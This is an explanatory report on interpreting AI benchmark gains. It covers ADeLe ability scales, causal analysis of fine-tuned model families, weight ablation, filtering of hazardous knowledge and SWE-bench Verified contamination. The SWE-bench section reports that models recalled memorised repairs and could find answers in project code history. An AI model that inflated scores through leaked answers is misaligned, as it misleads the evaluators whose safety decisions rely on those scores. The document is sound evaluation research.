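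The mix of questions also affects the result. If 90% of the level-4 reasoning questions also needed level-4 knowledge, the old model would have scored 26% at that level instead of 50%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands correlate in the question set. An ADeLe ability score therefore depends partly on the questions, though not on which other models took the test.

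*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's research blog, describes the same weakness. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at natural science may fail a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in science. The failure lowers its mathematics score but doesn't count towards its science score. According to the analysis, one ability can also replace another. A model might calculate the distance between two villages from several documents, or just know the answer.

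A researcher can avoid much of this by going back to the ratings. In the example with the two halves, comparing the models only on reasoning questions that need little knowledge correctly shows no gain. But it is hard to find enough of these questions. Zhou and colleagues say that questions with high reasoning demands and low demands of other kinds are hard to write, and they found only a few in their collection.

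### Scales from human psychology

The cognitive scales come from research on humans, animals and AI, and they leave out human abilities, such as working memory, that the researchers thought revealed little about AI. But the levels still describe what is hard for people. Different things may be hard for language models, or their abilities may not match any human category.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters little, provided that researchers then test which ones predict success. The supplement offers some support for this, since two other sets of categories, including Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals, reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on new questions from known tasks. The ADeLe scales are therefore more useful than those two alternatives, but models may not have abilities that correspond to them, because a scale can predict failure just by tracking something else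 that makes questions hard.

### Whether the named ability caused the success

Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal. If a question demands level 4 of an ability and a model has only level 2, they predict failure and attribute it to that shortfall. This explanation works reasonably well when the model easily meets every other demand. Successes are harder to explain, because a model may get the right answer without using the ability the raters had in mind.

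One example is a question about treating back pain in a patient whose breast cancer had spread to the bone. Both GPT-4o and the human raters rated it level 5 for applied science, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. The supplement calls such cases strange and suggests that the raters were wrong or that something outside the scales affected the result. The question had ten answer options, so the model may have ruled some out.

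Scores may also rise because questions leaked into a model's training data. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that ADeLe's questions come from public benchmarks. Atypicality is meant to account for familiarity, but it is a guess about how common a question is and is the same for every model, so it can't show that one developer trained on a question and another didn't. In the table with Models A and B, a successor that had memorised answers to the hardest reasoning questions could produce the same scores as one that reasoned better.

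New questions would help to separate these explanations. A language model can easily rate them on ADeLe's scales, so a tester could check whether the gain also appears on unpublished questions with the same demands. A stronger test would raise one demand while holding the others constant. Zhou and colleagues recommend writing such questions for reasoning, but their published results come from existing benchmarks.

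### Later uses and the limit at level 5

Other researchers have adopted the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions that can replace a whole benchmark, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses ADeLe in a study of models' propensities, or behavioural tendencies.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* follows 21 models over time and combines the scales into ten groups. It finds steady improvement in all ten, and at least one model has now passed level 5 in each. In the seven groups that allowed a comparison with students, the best models overtook good 13-to-14-year-olds between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

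Scores above 5 are much less certain, however, because none of the ADeLe questions has a rating above that level. Suppose a model succeeds on 88% of level-4 questions and 82% of level-5 questions. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at level 8.2. If the model had succeeded on 84% of the level-5 questions, the curve would reach 50% at level 10. Those two percentage points, which could easily be luck on scales with few hard questions, would raise the ability score by almost two levels. To keep the curves from flattening out, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, but no data support that part of the curve.

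The shortage of hard questions isn't unique to ADeLe. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates 19,535 benchmark questions on eight other scales, and no question reaches level 5 on any of them. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of levels, from 5 to 10, for the hardest questions.

The scales would also have to change to be useful for dangerous capability thresholds. The natural science scale is too broad, like the science scale of the four-ability index, and no scale covers finding or exploiting software flaws. All the questions are text-only, and the models answered them without tools. Researchers can add scales, but a scale for finding software flaws would be informative only if the questions varied in how much of that ability they demanded, independently of the programming knowledge they required and the length of the task.

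## Whether fine-tuning improved mathematics or instruction following

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. If a fine-tuned model scores higher in mathematics than its base model, it may have become better at mathematics or at something else that mathematics tests reward, such as following instructions. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which abilities affect which others from scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their main result comes from more than 1,500 models fine-tuned from four base models.

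### The base model as a confounder

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. On a leaderboard, the base model is a confounder because a stronger base model tends to raise every score of the models fine-tuned from it.

Suppose models fine-tuned from a weak base score 40 or 50 on instruction following, and all score 10 in mathematics. Models fine-tuned from a strong base score 60 or 70 on instruction following, and all score 30 in mathematics. Within each family, models that follow instructions better score no higher in mathematics. But a straight line fitted to all the models predicts 8 extra points in mathematics for every 10 extra points in instruction following.

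The base model also affects how much fine-tuning helps. Jin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning raised scores by about 14 points on IFEval (instruction following) and nearly 4 on MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics), and lowered them by about 4 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Qwen models gained more than Llama models on IFEval and MATH Level 5. Jin and colleagues warn that these figures measure the effect of fine-tuning only if people fine-tune different base models in similar ways. That is doubtful, because someone who wants a mathematics model may choose Qwen for how well it responds to mathematical training.

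Jin and colleagues controlled for the base model by analysing each family separately. The leaderboard doesn't list base models reliably, so they inferred them for 3,360 of 4,576 models from names, architectures and parameter counts. Analysing each family separately doesn't remove every common cause, because a developer who fine-tunes on both instructions and mathematics problems may raise both scores without either ability affecting the other.

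### Two assumptions

Jin and colleagues assume that the abilities within each family follow a linear causal model. With three abilities, it is

z₁ = ε₁

z₂ = az₁ + ε₂

z₃ = bz₁ + cz₂ + ε₃

The z's are the abilities, and the ε's are separate influences on each, such as training data aimed at that ability. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* may differ between families. The model is causal because it predicts the effects of interventions. If a developer raises z₁ by one point, z₂ rises by *a* points, but raising z₂ does not change z₁.

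They also assume that the same linear mapping connects abilities to scores in every family, which is the equal-loadings condition from the IQ studies. As a partial check, they ran a principal component analysis on each of the eight largest families. The three leading components spanned nearly the same space in five families, but not in the three that came from Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then dropped one of the five, Qwen2-7B, because the causal model fitted better without it. The remaining four are the families in which the assumptions looked most plausible, so the results may not hold in other families.

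### Learning from the differences between families

Causal representation learning is the search for hidden causes and the links between them. Within one family of models, many sets of abilities fit the scores equally well, just as rotated factors fit the data equally well in factor analysis. Comparing families can rule out some of these sets.

Suppose there are only two abilities, and z₁ affects z₂ with a weight of 1 in family A and 3 in family B. If the separate influences on the abilities are independent and not normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover them from the scores. It finds z₁ and z₂ − z₁ in family A, and z₁ and z₂ − 3z₁ in family B. Only z₁ appears in both families, so z₁ must be the ability that affects the other. If the weight were 1 in both families, the analysis would find the same pair twice, and we couldn't tell which ability affects the other.

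With three abilities, the algorithm looks for a combination of scores that all the families share, removes it, and repeats the search on what is left. Jin and Syrgkanis proved in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) that this works in the ideal case if there are at least as many families as abilities and the weights differ enough between families.

Even then, several solutions remain. In the two-family example, replacing the second ability with z₂ − z₁ changes its weights from 1 and 3 to 0 and 2 but leaves the predicted scores the same. The data determine how much the weights differ between families, but not the weights themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis showed that this ambiguity is unavoidable with data of this kind.

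For each factor, Jin and colleagues chose the version that best matched a single benchmark. This makes the factors easier to name, but it also affects how strongly linked they appear.

### Reasoning, then instructions, then mathematics

The first factor closely matched scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, so Jin and colleagues interpret it as general ability. The second matched IFEval, and the third was almost identical to the MATH score. These are the estimated weights of the links:

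| Base model | General ability to instruction following | Instruction following to mathematics | General ability directly to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

General ability seems to depend mostly on the original training. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard followed the computing power used in that training more closely than IFEval scores did, and fine-tuning a model on BIG-Bench Hard barely improved its score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise reports that this computing power largely determines the scores models can reach after further training. Mathematics is an exception because the best attainable scores keep shifting.

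The last column of the table implies, oddly, that general reasoning helps with hard mathematics almost entirely by making models better at following instructions. One possible reason is that the second factor mixes instruction following with mathematics. Its formula gives a weight of 0.93 to the IFEval score and 0.77 to the MATH score, so a model that gained 10 points on MATH and nothing on the other five benchmarks would appear to improve by 7.7 points at instruction following.

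### Training on instructions alone

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect than leaderboard scores. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own 500 or so prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. The table shows the models' percentage scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
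| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |

Only the two Qwen models improved in mathematics, one by 5 points and the other by 3. The test has 1,324 problems, so the 5-point gain is about three times the standard error and the 3-point gain less than twice. The four model families used to build the causal model include Llama-3-8B but not Gemma. Applying the fitted weights to the changes in scores gives an expected MATH gain of about 9 points for Llama-3-8B and more than 11 for each Qwen model. The actual gains were 0 for Llama-3-8B and 5 and 3 for the Qwen models.

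Llama-3-8B may have been too weak at hard mathematics for better compliance to help. Still, the experiment supports little more than a link from instruction following to mathematics scores in Qwen models. The IFEval gains are hard to interpret because the training prompts came from the test.

### Better reasoning or a better answer format

Instruction training could raise a mathematics score in two main ways. The model may reason better, for example because it reads the problem more carefully. Or it may reason exactly as before but write its answer in the form the scoring program requires. Jin and colleagues mention both careful reading and correct formatting, and say that gains on MATH may come partly from instruction following.

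Formatting had already distorted scores on this test. Until early 2025, the leaderboard counted an answer only if the model ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 models with a more flexible program in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), and the average rose by 4.66 points, while the scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Jin and colleagues used a larger set of models, so their leaderboard data probably date from after this correction, but no scoring program recognises every correct answer.

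Instruction training can also make formatting worse. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why the model had scored below its base model in mathematics. The leaderboard's maintainers replied that it wasn't using the required sentence. They had noticed that heavily instruction-tuned models were losing the ability to copy a format from examples in the prompt.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to score the same answers again with a different program. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for models trained by reinforcement learning on mostly mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. Such models often score higher on unrelated multiple-choice tests too. Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after this training. The average gain was 22.5 points with publicly available scoring programs, most of which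 look first for an answer in a box, and 4.0 points with a program that also recognised answers stated in the text. So 82% of the original gain came from a change of format.

The share of the gain that comes from formatting varies a great deal. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, it was almost zero. On two free-form mathematics tests, the models already boxed nearly all their answers before the training, so scoring with programs that read boxes showed almost no gain from formatting there either. A tester can't assume that formatting explains a rise in mathematics scores, but re-scoring the answers to check takes little work if someone has kept them. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, if 28% of the original model's answers were correct but the program recognised only 23%, re-scoring would remove the whole gain.

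Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave every model the same short training on a test before comparing them. Each model first learned from a single solved example and then practised on the test questions, with its own most common answer treated as correct. The reported scores of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points higher than the base model's, but this gap almost vanished after the short training. Models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. The short training may have taught the base model some of the same reasoning habits as the fine-tuning, so the near-disappearance of the gap doesn't prove that the original gain came only from familiarity with the test.

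Some gains seem to go beyond formatting. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy rose along with the share of boxed answers, but on three mathematics tests it kept rising after that share levelled off. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on complex instructions raised scores on nearly all of six mathematics benchmarks, and attributes this to better reasoning. That may be right, but higher scores alone don't rule out better formatting as the cause.

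A model can also become more reliable without learning to solve anything new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. On a single random try, it succeeded about 24% of the time.

The influence may also run from mathematics to instruction following. According to *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), training models to reason often makes them worse at obeying constraints in a user's request. The three-step model leaves this out because its effects run in only one direction.

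### Adding two more families

Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B added to see how much the result depended on the choice of base models. The first factor now represented a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised abilities, rather than general ability. The link from general ability to instruction following is therefore fragile. The two new families had only 65 and 94 models, while each of the others had more than 150, so small samples may partly explain the change.

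The link from instruction following to mathematics was more consistent. It was positive in all six families and again stronger in the Qwen models (0.41 to 0.57) than in the Llama models (0.12 to 0.19). This is encouraging, but four of the six families were the same as before, so it isn't an independent replication.

They also applied the method to three mathematics subjects from the knowledge test MMLU, using other base models. College mathematics came out as the foundation for elementary and high-school mathematics, which they call counterintuitive. This is another reason for caution, because it suggests that the order of the factors doesn't always show which abilities build on which.

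### What frontier models would require

An outsider could not repeat this study on the leading commercial models. Their developers don't usually reveal which models share a base, and the clues that Jin and colleagues used, such as parameter counts, are mostly secret too. Guessing would be risky, because grouping models with different bases into one family would bring back the confounding that the method is meant to remove.

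Developers could do this analysis themselves. They would need scores for many fine-tuned versions of at least as many base models as there are abilities to separate, all tested in the same way. The versions would have to be trained on different data, so a hundred successive snapshots of one training run, which all reflect the same mixture of data, would be a poor substitute. To let outsiders check the analysis, a company could publish the scores with an anonymous label for each base model, without revealing anything else about it.

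A controlled experiment would be a simpler way to explain a single gain. The developer could train two copies of the same base model, one with the data aimed at a particular skill and one without it, then test both under the same conditions and keep the answers for re-scoring.

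## Disabling parts of a model to find which abilities a benchmark uses

Training two copies of a large model to explain one score gain takes a lot of compute. Disabling part of a finished model takes much less, and it gives more direct evidence than correlations between scores. If a model does far worse in mathematics after researchers remove a certain group of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), those weights contributed to its mathematics score. Researchers call this an ablation. They can also ablate training data or parts of the input.

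### Finding the weights for ten abilities

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) used ablation to work out which abilities ten common benchmarks draw on. It took ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and the recall of stored facts. For each ability, an OpenAI model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. A deductive question, for example, gives premises and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows.

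The next step was to find the weights that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses for each set of questions. Every weight θ received a score:

importance = |slope × θ|

The slope is how fast the model's error on the questions changes as the weight changes, so multiplying the weight by the slope estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1.

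For each of ten abilities, Kim and colleagues then made a damaged copy of the model by setting the top 1.024% of weights, about 58 million, to zero. They had tried shares from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose the smallest with a clear effect. They changed only the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each word's representation separately, because also zeroing weights in the attention layers, which carry information between words, was too destructive. Accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell from 77% to 9% when they chose the top 1.024% for quantitative reasoning from all the weights, but only to 74% when they chose from the MLP weights.

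### The Ability Impact Score

They measured each effect with an Ability Impact Score (AIS):

AIS = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − chance score)

A score of 1 means the ablation reduced the model to guessing, and 0 means it made no difference. On GSM8K the chance score is 0 because the model has to write out its answer, so the drop from 77.3% to 74.2% gives a score of (77.3 − 74.2) / 77.3, or 0.04.

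The AIS is negative if the model does better after the ablation. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test before the ablation and 61% after it. Its AIS is (60 − 61) / (60 − 25), or −0.03.

The published scores don't always match the published accuracies. For quantitative reasoning on GSM8K, the paper's table of scores lists 0.06, but the accuracies imply 0.04. On Natural Questions Open, a set of trivia questions without answer options, ablating contextual recall lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%, which implies an AIS of 0.33, but the table lists 0.09. Small differences between the scores therefore deserve little weight.

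### What the benchmarks depended on

Here are the published scores for five of the ten benchmarks.

| Ablated ability | GSM8K | LogiQA | CommonsenseQA | Natural Questions Open | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.273 |
| Contextual recall | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.149 |
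| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.168 |
| Knowledge recall | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.266 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.227 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.328 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.130 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.094 | 0.243 |

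Accuracy on every benchmark fell under several different ablations, so Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks test mixtures of abilities. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had the broadest mixture, with all ten scores between 0.09 and 0.13.

GSM8K depended most on knowledge recall and semantic relationships (who or what is related to whom), while quantitative reasoning tied for sixth place. This is surprising for a mathematics test, but first and sixth place differ by only about two percentage points of accuracy.

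Benchmarks with similar labels had different profiles. CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions Open both count as knowledge tests, but inductive reasoning had the highest of the ten scores on CommonsenseQA and the lowest on Natural Questions Open. LogiQA, a logic test, depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance because, for example, ablating knowledge recall raised the LogiQA score. They put such gains at one to two percentage points. But an AIS of −0.010 on a four-option test means a gain of less than one point, whatever the original score was, so chance could explain it.

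Other scores are hard to interpret literally. Natural Questions Open consists of factual questions, but it depended more on spatial reasoning than on knowledge recall. The weights that matter for the spatial questions probably also serve another function.

### Checks on the questions and on other models

Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each read 50 of the diagnostic questions and chose the ability they thought each one tested. Their choices matched the intended label 92% of the time overall, and 74% of the time for the least recognisable ability. This is good evidence that the questions appear to people to test the intended abilities, but it doesn't show that a model uses those abilities to answer them.

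Kim and colleagues also profiled Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but their comparison gives little evidence that the three models rely on the same abilities. They measured how similar the models' profiles were on each benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpreted the average of 0.64 as broad agreement. But by the measure's formula, two profiles with ten evenly spaced scores in exactly opposite order would also get 0.64.

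### Damage unrelated to the ability

Zeroing 58 million weights may lower a score whatever those weights do. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would control for this, but Kim and colleagues don't report doing so. If zeroing random weights lowered the GSM8K score by 4%, the ten scores in that column, which range from 0.044 to 0.091, would fall to between 0.004 and 0.051. Kim and colleagues also don't report whether zeroing the "spatial" weights made the model worse at the spatial questions, or whether it hurt performance on those questions more than on the others.

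Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) show the value of a random control in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in six models, including the same Llama model. They disabled different small sets of the Llama model's 1,024 heads and used a regression to estimate which ones mattered for GSM8K. Disabling the top five lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and the average of four general tests by only 1.0. Disabling five random heads lowered GSM8K by 6.0 points, so most of the 40.6-point drop came from disabling those particular heads.

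The search also found "universal" heads that nearly every ability depends on. Disabling one lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, programming by 63 and the general tests by 38. The damaged model often repeated a single sentence of its working. A tester who looked only at mathematics scores could have mistaken this head for one specific to mathematics.

Fluent text doesn't rule out hidden damage either, although Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign that their MLP ablations were selective. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the MLP neurons from GPT-2, an early language model. A well-studied group of 26 attention heads normally lets GPT-2 predict which of two people a sentence will name next. All 26 heads were still there, but the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.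 Yet it scored better than a version with randomly removed heads on the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

Abilities can also affect one another without sharing many weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies separate sets of weights for abilities such as refusing a request and explaining why it is harmful. Any two sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights, yet removing one set could still impair another ability.

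### Dependence that ablation misses

Quantitative reasoning may instead have scored low on GSM8K because Kim and colleagues' ablation missed the weights that matter most for it. Much of the Llama model's arithmetic depends on attention heads, which they left intact. Earlier research found that one of the two most important heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

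Redundant weights can hide a benchmark's dependence on an ability. Suppose either of two groups of weights can do the arithmetic a test requires. Disabling only one group leaves the score unchanged, so the AIS is 0, even though no model could pass the test without arithmetic.

Something similar may happen with knowledge. Bair and colleagues looked for the attention heads that models use to answer WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, disabling the five most important heads for the biology questions lowered the score only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The model uses biological knowledge to answer these questions, but that knowledge may be spread widely or stored outside the attention heads.

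In two smaller Llama models, disabling a single attention head reduced WMDP scores to about the level of guessing. Disabling it had the same effect on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same multiple-choice format, but not on other language tests. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles the format rather than the knowledge.

### Separating knowledge during training

If knowledge is spread through a model, developers can try to gather it in one place. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model with some weights reserved for biology. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only those weights, which were set to zero afterwards. The model lost much of its knowledge of biology and kept most other knowledge, though training on general knowledge took about 6% more computation.

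A later method, REX, does this with finished models. It works on models made of many "experts", groups of weights of which only a few are active for each word. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts, trained hazardous knowledge into them and then removed them. After they also cleaned up the remaining weights, a Qwen model's score on WMDP's biology questions was 48.4 points lower, while its MMLU score changed by less than 3 points. So hazardous knowledge can be made separable, but it may not have been separate in the original model.

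Filtering the training data avoids having to find the right weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and amount of text, but for some models they removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. In a version that prevents this shortcut by having models judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated tests didn't noticeably fall. They could still answer questions about biological threats when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so the filter had removed knowledge but not the ability to use it.

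Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and word fragments about medicine, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size. But neighbouring subjects are hard to protect completely. *DETER* (2026), which actively trains models away from medical knowledge, reports some loss in biology too.

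Data ablation also needs controls. *Bergson* (2026) describes a test in which filtering out the text that seemed most useful for biosecurity questions raised a model's error by 0.062, while filtering out random text raised it by 0.003. A matched model trained on the unfiltered data is just as important. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with them.

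### From "needed" to "improved"

Even a perfect ablation of one model would show only which abilities its score depends on. In the equation for a change in scores, this is information about the loadings, L, and not about the change in abilities, f′ − f. A model's GSM8K score may depend on knowledge recall more than on any other ability, even if its latest gain came entirely from better arithmetic.

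A score can also rise without the model gaining an ability. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads that lower a model's scores. Disabling at most three heads raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on an arithmetic test. They chose the heads using other questions, so the gain isn't just overfitting. Gains on reading, common-sense and programming tests were smaller. Removing a head may help one task and harm another, possibly because training has to compromise between tasks that use the same information differently.

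The most direct way to study a change is to disable the same part in both the older and the newer model. In this invented example, the scores are percentages on a mathematics test.

| Model | Intact | Arithmetic heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 30 | 58 |
| Newer model, case 1 | 75 | 30 | 73 |
| Newer model, case 2 | 75 | 45 | 73 |

In case 1, the 15-point gain disappears when the arithmetic heads are disabled, so the gain depends on them. In case 2, the whole gain remains, which suggests it came from elsewhere.

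Neither conclusion is certain. In case 1, the newer model may misread fewer problems. Without working arithmetic it would still fail them, so the gain would disappear even though arithmetic hadn't improved. In case 2, the newer model may have developed a second set of arithmetic heads. A way to check is to transplant the newer model's heads into the older one. If the older model's score rises, those heads carry at least part of the gain. Bair and colleagues cite a 2023 study that did this with small groups of neurons from fine-tuned models.

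Results like case 1 occur in practice. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from base models and from versions given three kinds of further training. Layer 23 in the Qwen models and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models were critical for mathematics both before and after the further training. Removing a critical layer typically cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. They conclude that further training refines the model without restructuring its mathematical reasoning. That is plausible, but a layer contains hundreds of millions of weights, so it could change a great deal and still be critical.

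Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made a finer comparison. They matched features, patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, across snapshots of a single training run. For each snapshot, they estimated how much disabling a feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They then compared the effects:

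RelIE = |later effect| / (|earlier effect| + |later effect|)

If the effect grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.75. With three snapshots, each snapshot's share is its effect divided by the sum of all three. In the model Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training. The feature therefore became important between the first two snapshots, when the model was also learning harder kinds of agreement between subject and verb.

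The ratio, however, doesn't distinguish harmful effects from helpful ones, so a feature that first hurts and later helps by the same amount gets 0.5, as if nothing had changed. It also doesn't measure whether a feature's effect is large enough to explain much of a score gain. The method has been easiest to apply to snapshots of one small model. If two models come from separate training runs, head 21 in one has no particular relation to head 21 in the other, so a tester first has to work out which parts correspond.

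## Whether coding scores rose through skill or familiarity with the test

AI companies rarely let outsiders disable parts of their leading models, but outsiders can still change the test by leaving out information that a model should need or by replacing public questions with new ones of the same kind. Researchers have done both with SWE-bench Verified, which from 2024 to early 2026 was the standard test of whether AI models can repair real software.

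### Repairing real software

The test has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets an issue, which is a description of a bug or missing feature posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The model has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the issue is resolved, and others check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model's code has to pass all of them.

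Most of the repairs are small. The *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Vals AI, an independent testing company, classes 455 of the 500 tasks as taking an hour or less.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) puts the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, at 40% to 52% in early 2025. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month OpenAI, which had created the test, advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that gains increasingly reflect how much of the test a model saw in training. OpenAI also tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, so a misleading gain could affect safety decisions.

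Scores kept rising anyway, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the test because the test is saturated.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the repair and rejected other correct ones.
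- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

One set of tests, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail. The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so the share in the whole benchmark may be much lower.

These flaws lower scores, but they also give an advantage to models that have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, a popular web framework, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Recall doesn't necessarily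 explain that rise, though, because earlier models may have solved many of the same tasks.

If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%. But Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Several explanations fit the total score. The model may have remembered the repairs, or become better at guessing what the projects' developers would do. It may also have found the answers in the projects' code history, which Epoch AI deleted from its own copy of the test to prevent cheating (*SWE-bench Verified*). Or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict in judging the problems flawed.

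OpenAI checked for exposure in training by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details it hadn't revealed. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a repair when given little more than the task's ID number. This is convincing evidence that the models were trained on some of the test. But OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so its results don't show how many points the exposure added to the models' scores.

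### Taking away the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only a project's name and an issue, without the code, and asked each model to name a file that needed changing. This ablates the input instead of the model's weights. Someone who has never seen a project needs its code to find a bug, so a model that still succeeds must be getting the information from somewhere else.

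That source needn't be a memory of the task. Some issues mention the file, and a programmer who knows Django well could often guess it. Liang and colleagues therefore compared several sets of issues, and repeated the analysis without issues that contained file paths or import statements. These are the percentages of correct answers from OpenAI's o3:

| Source of the issues | Number | All issues | Without file paths |
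|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 | 70 |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55 | 47 |

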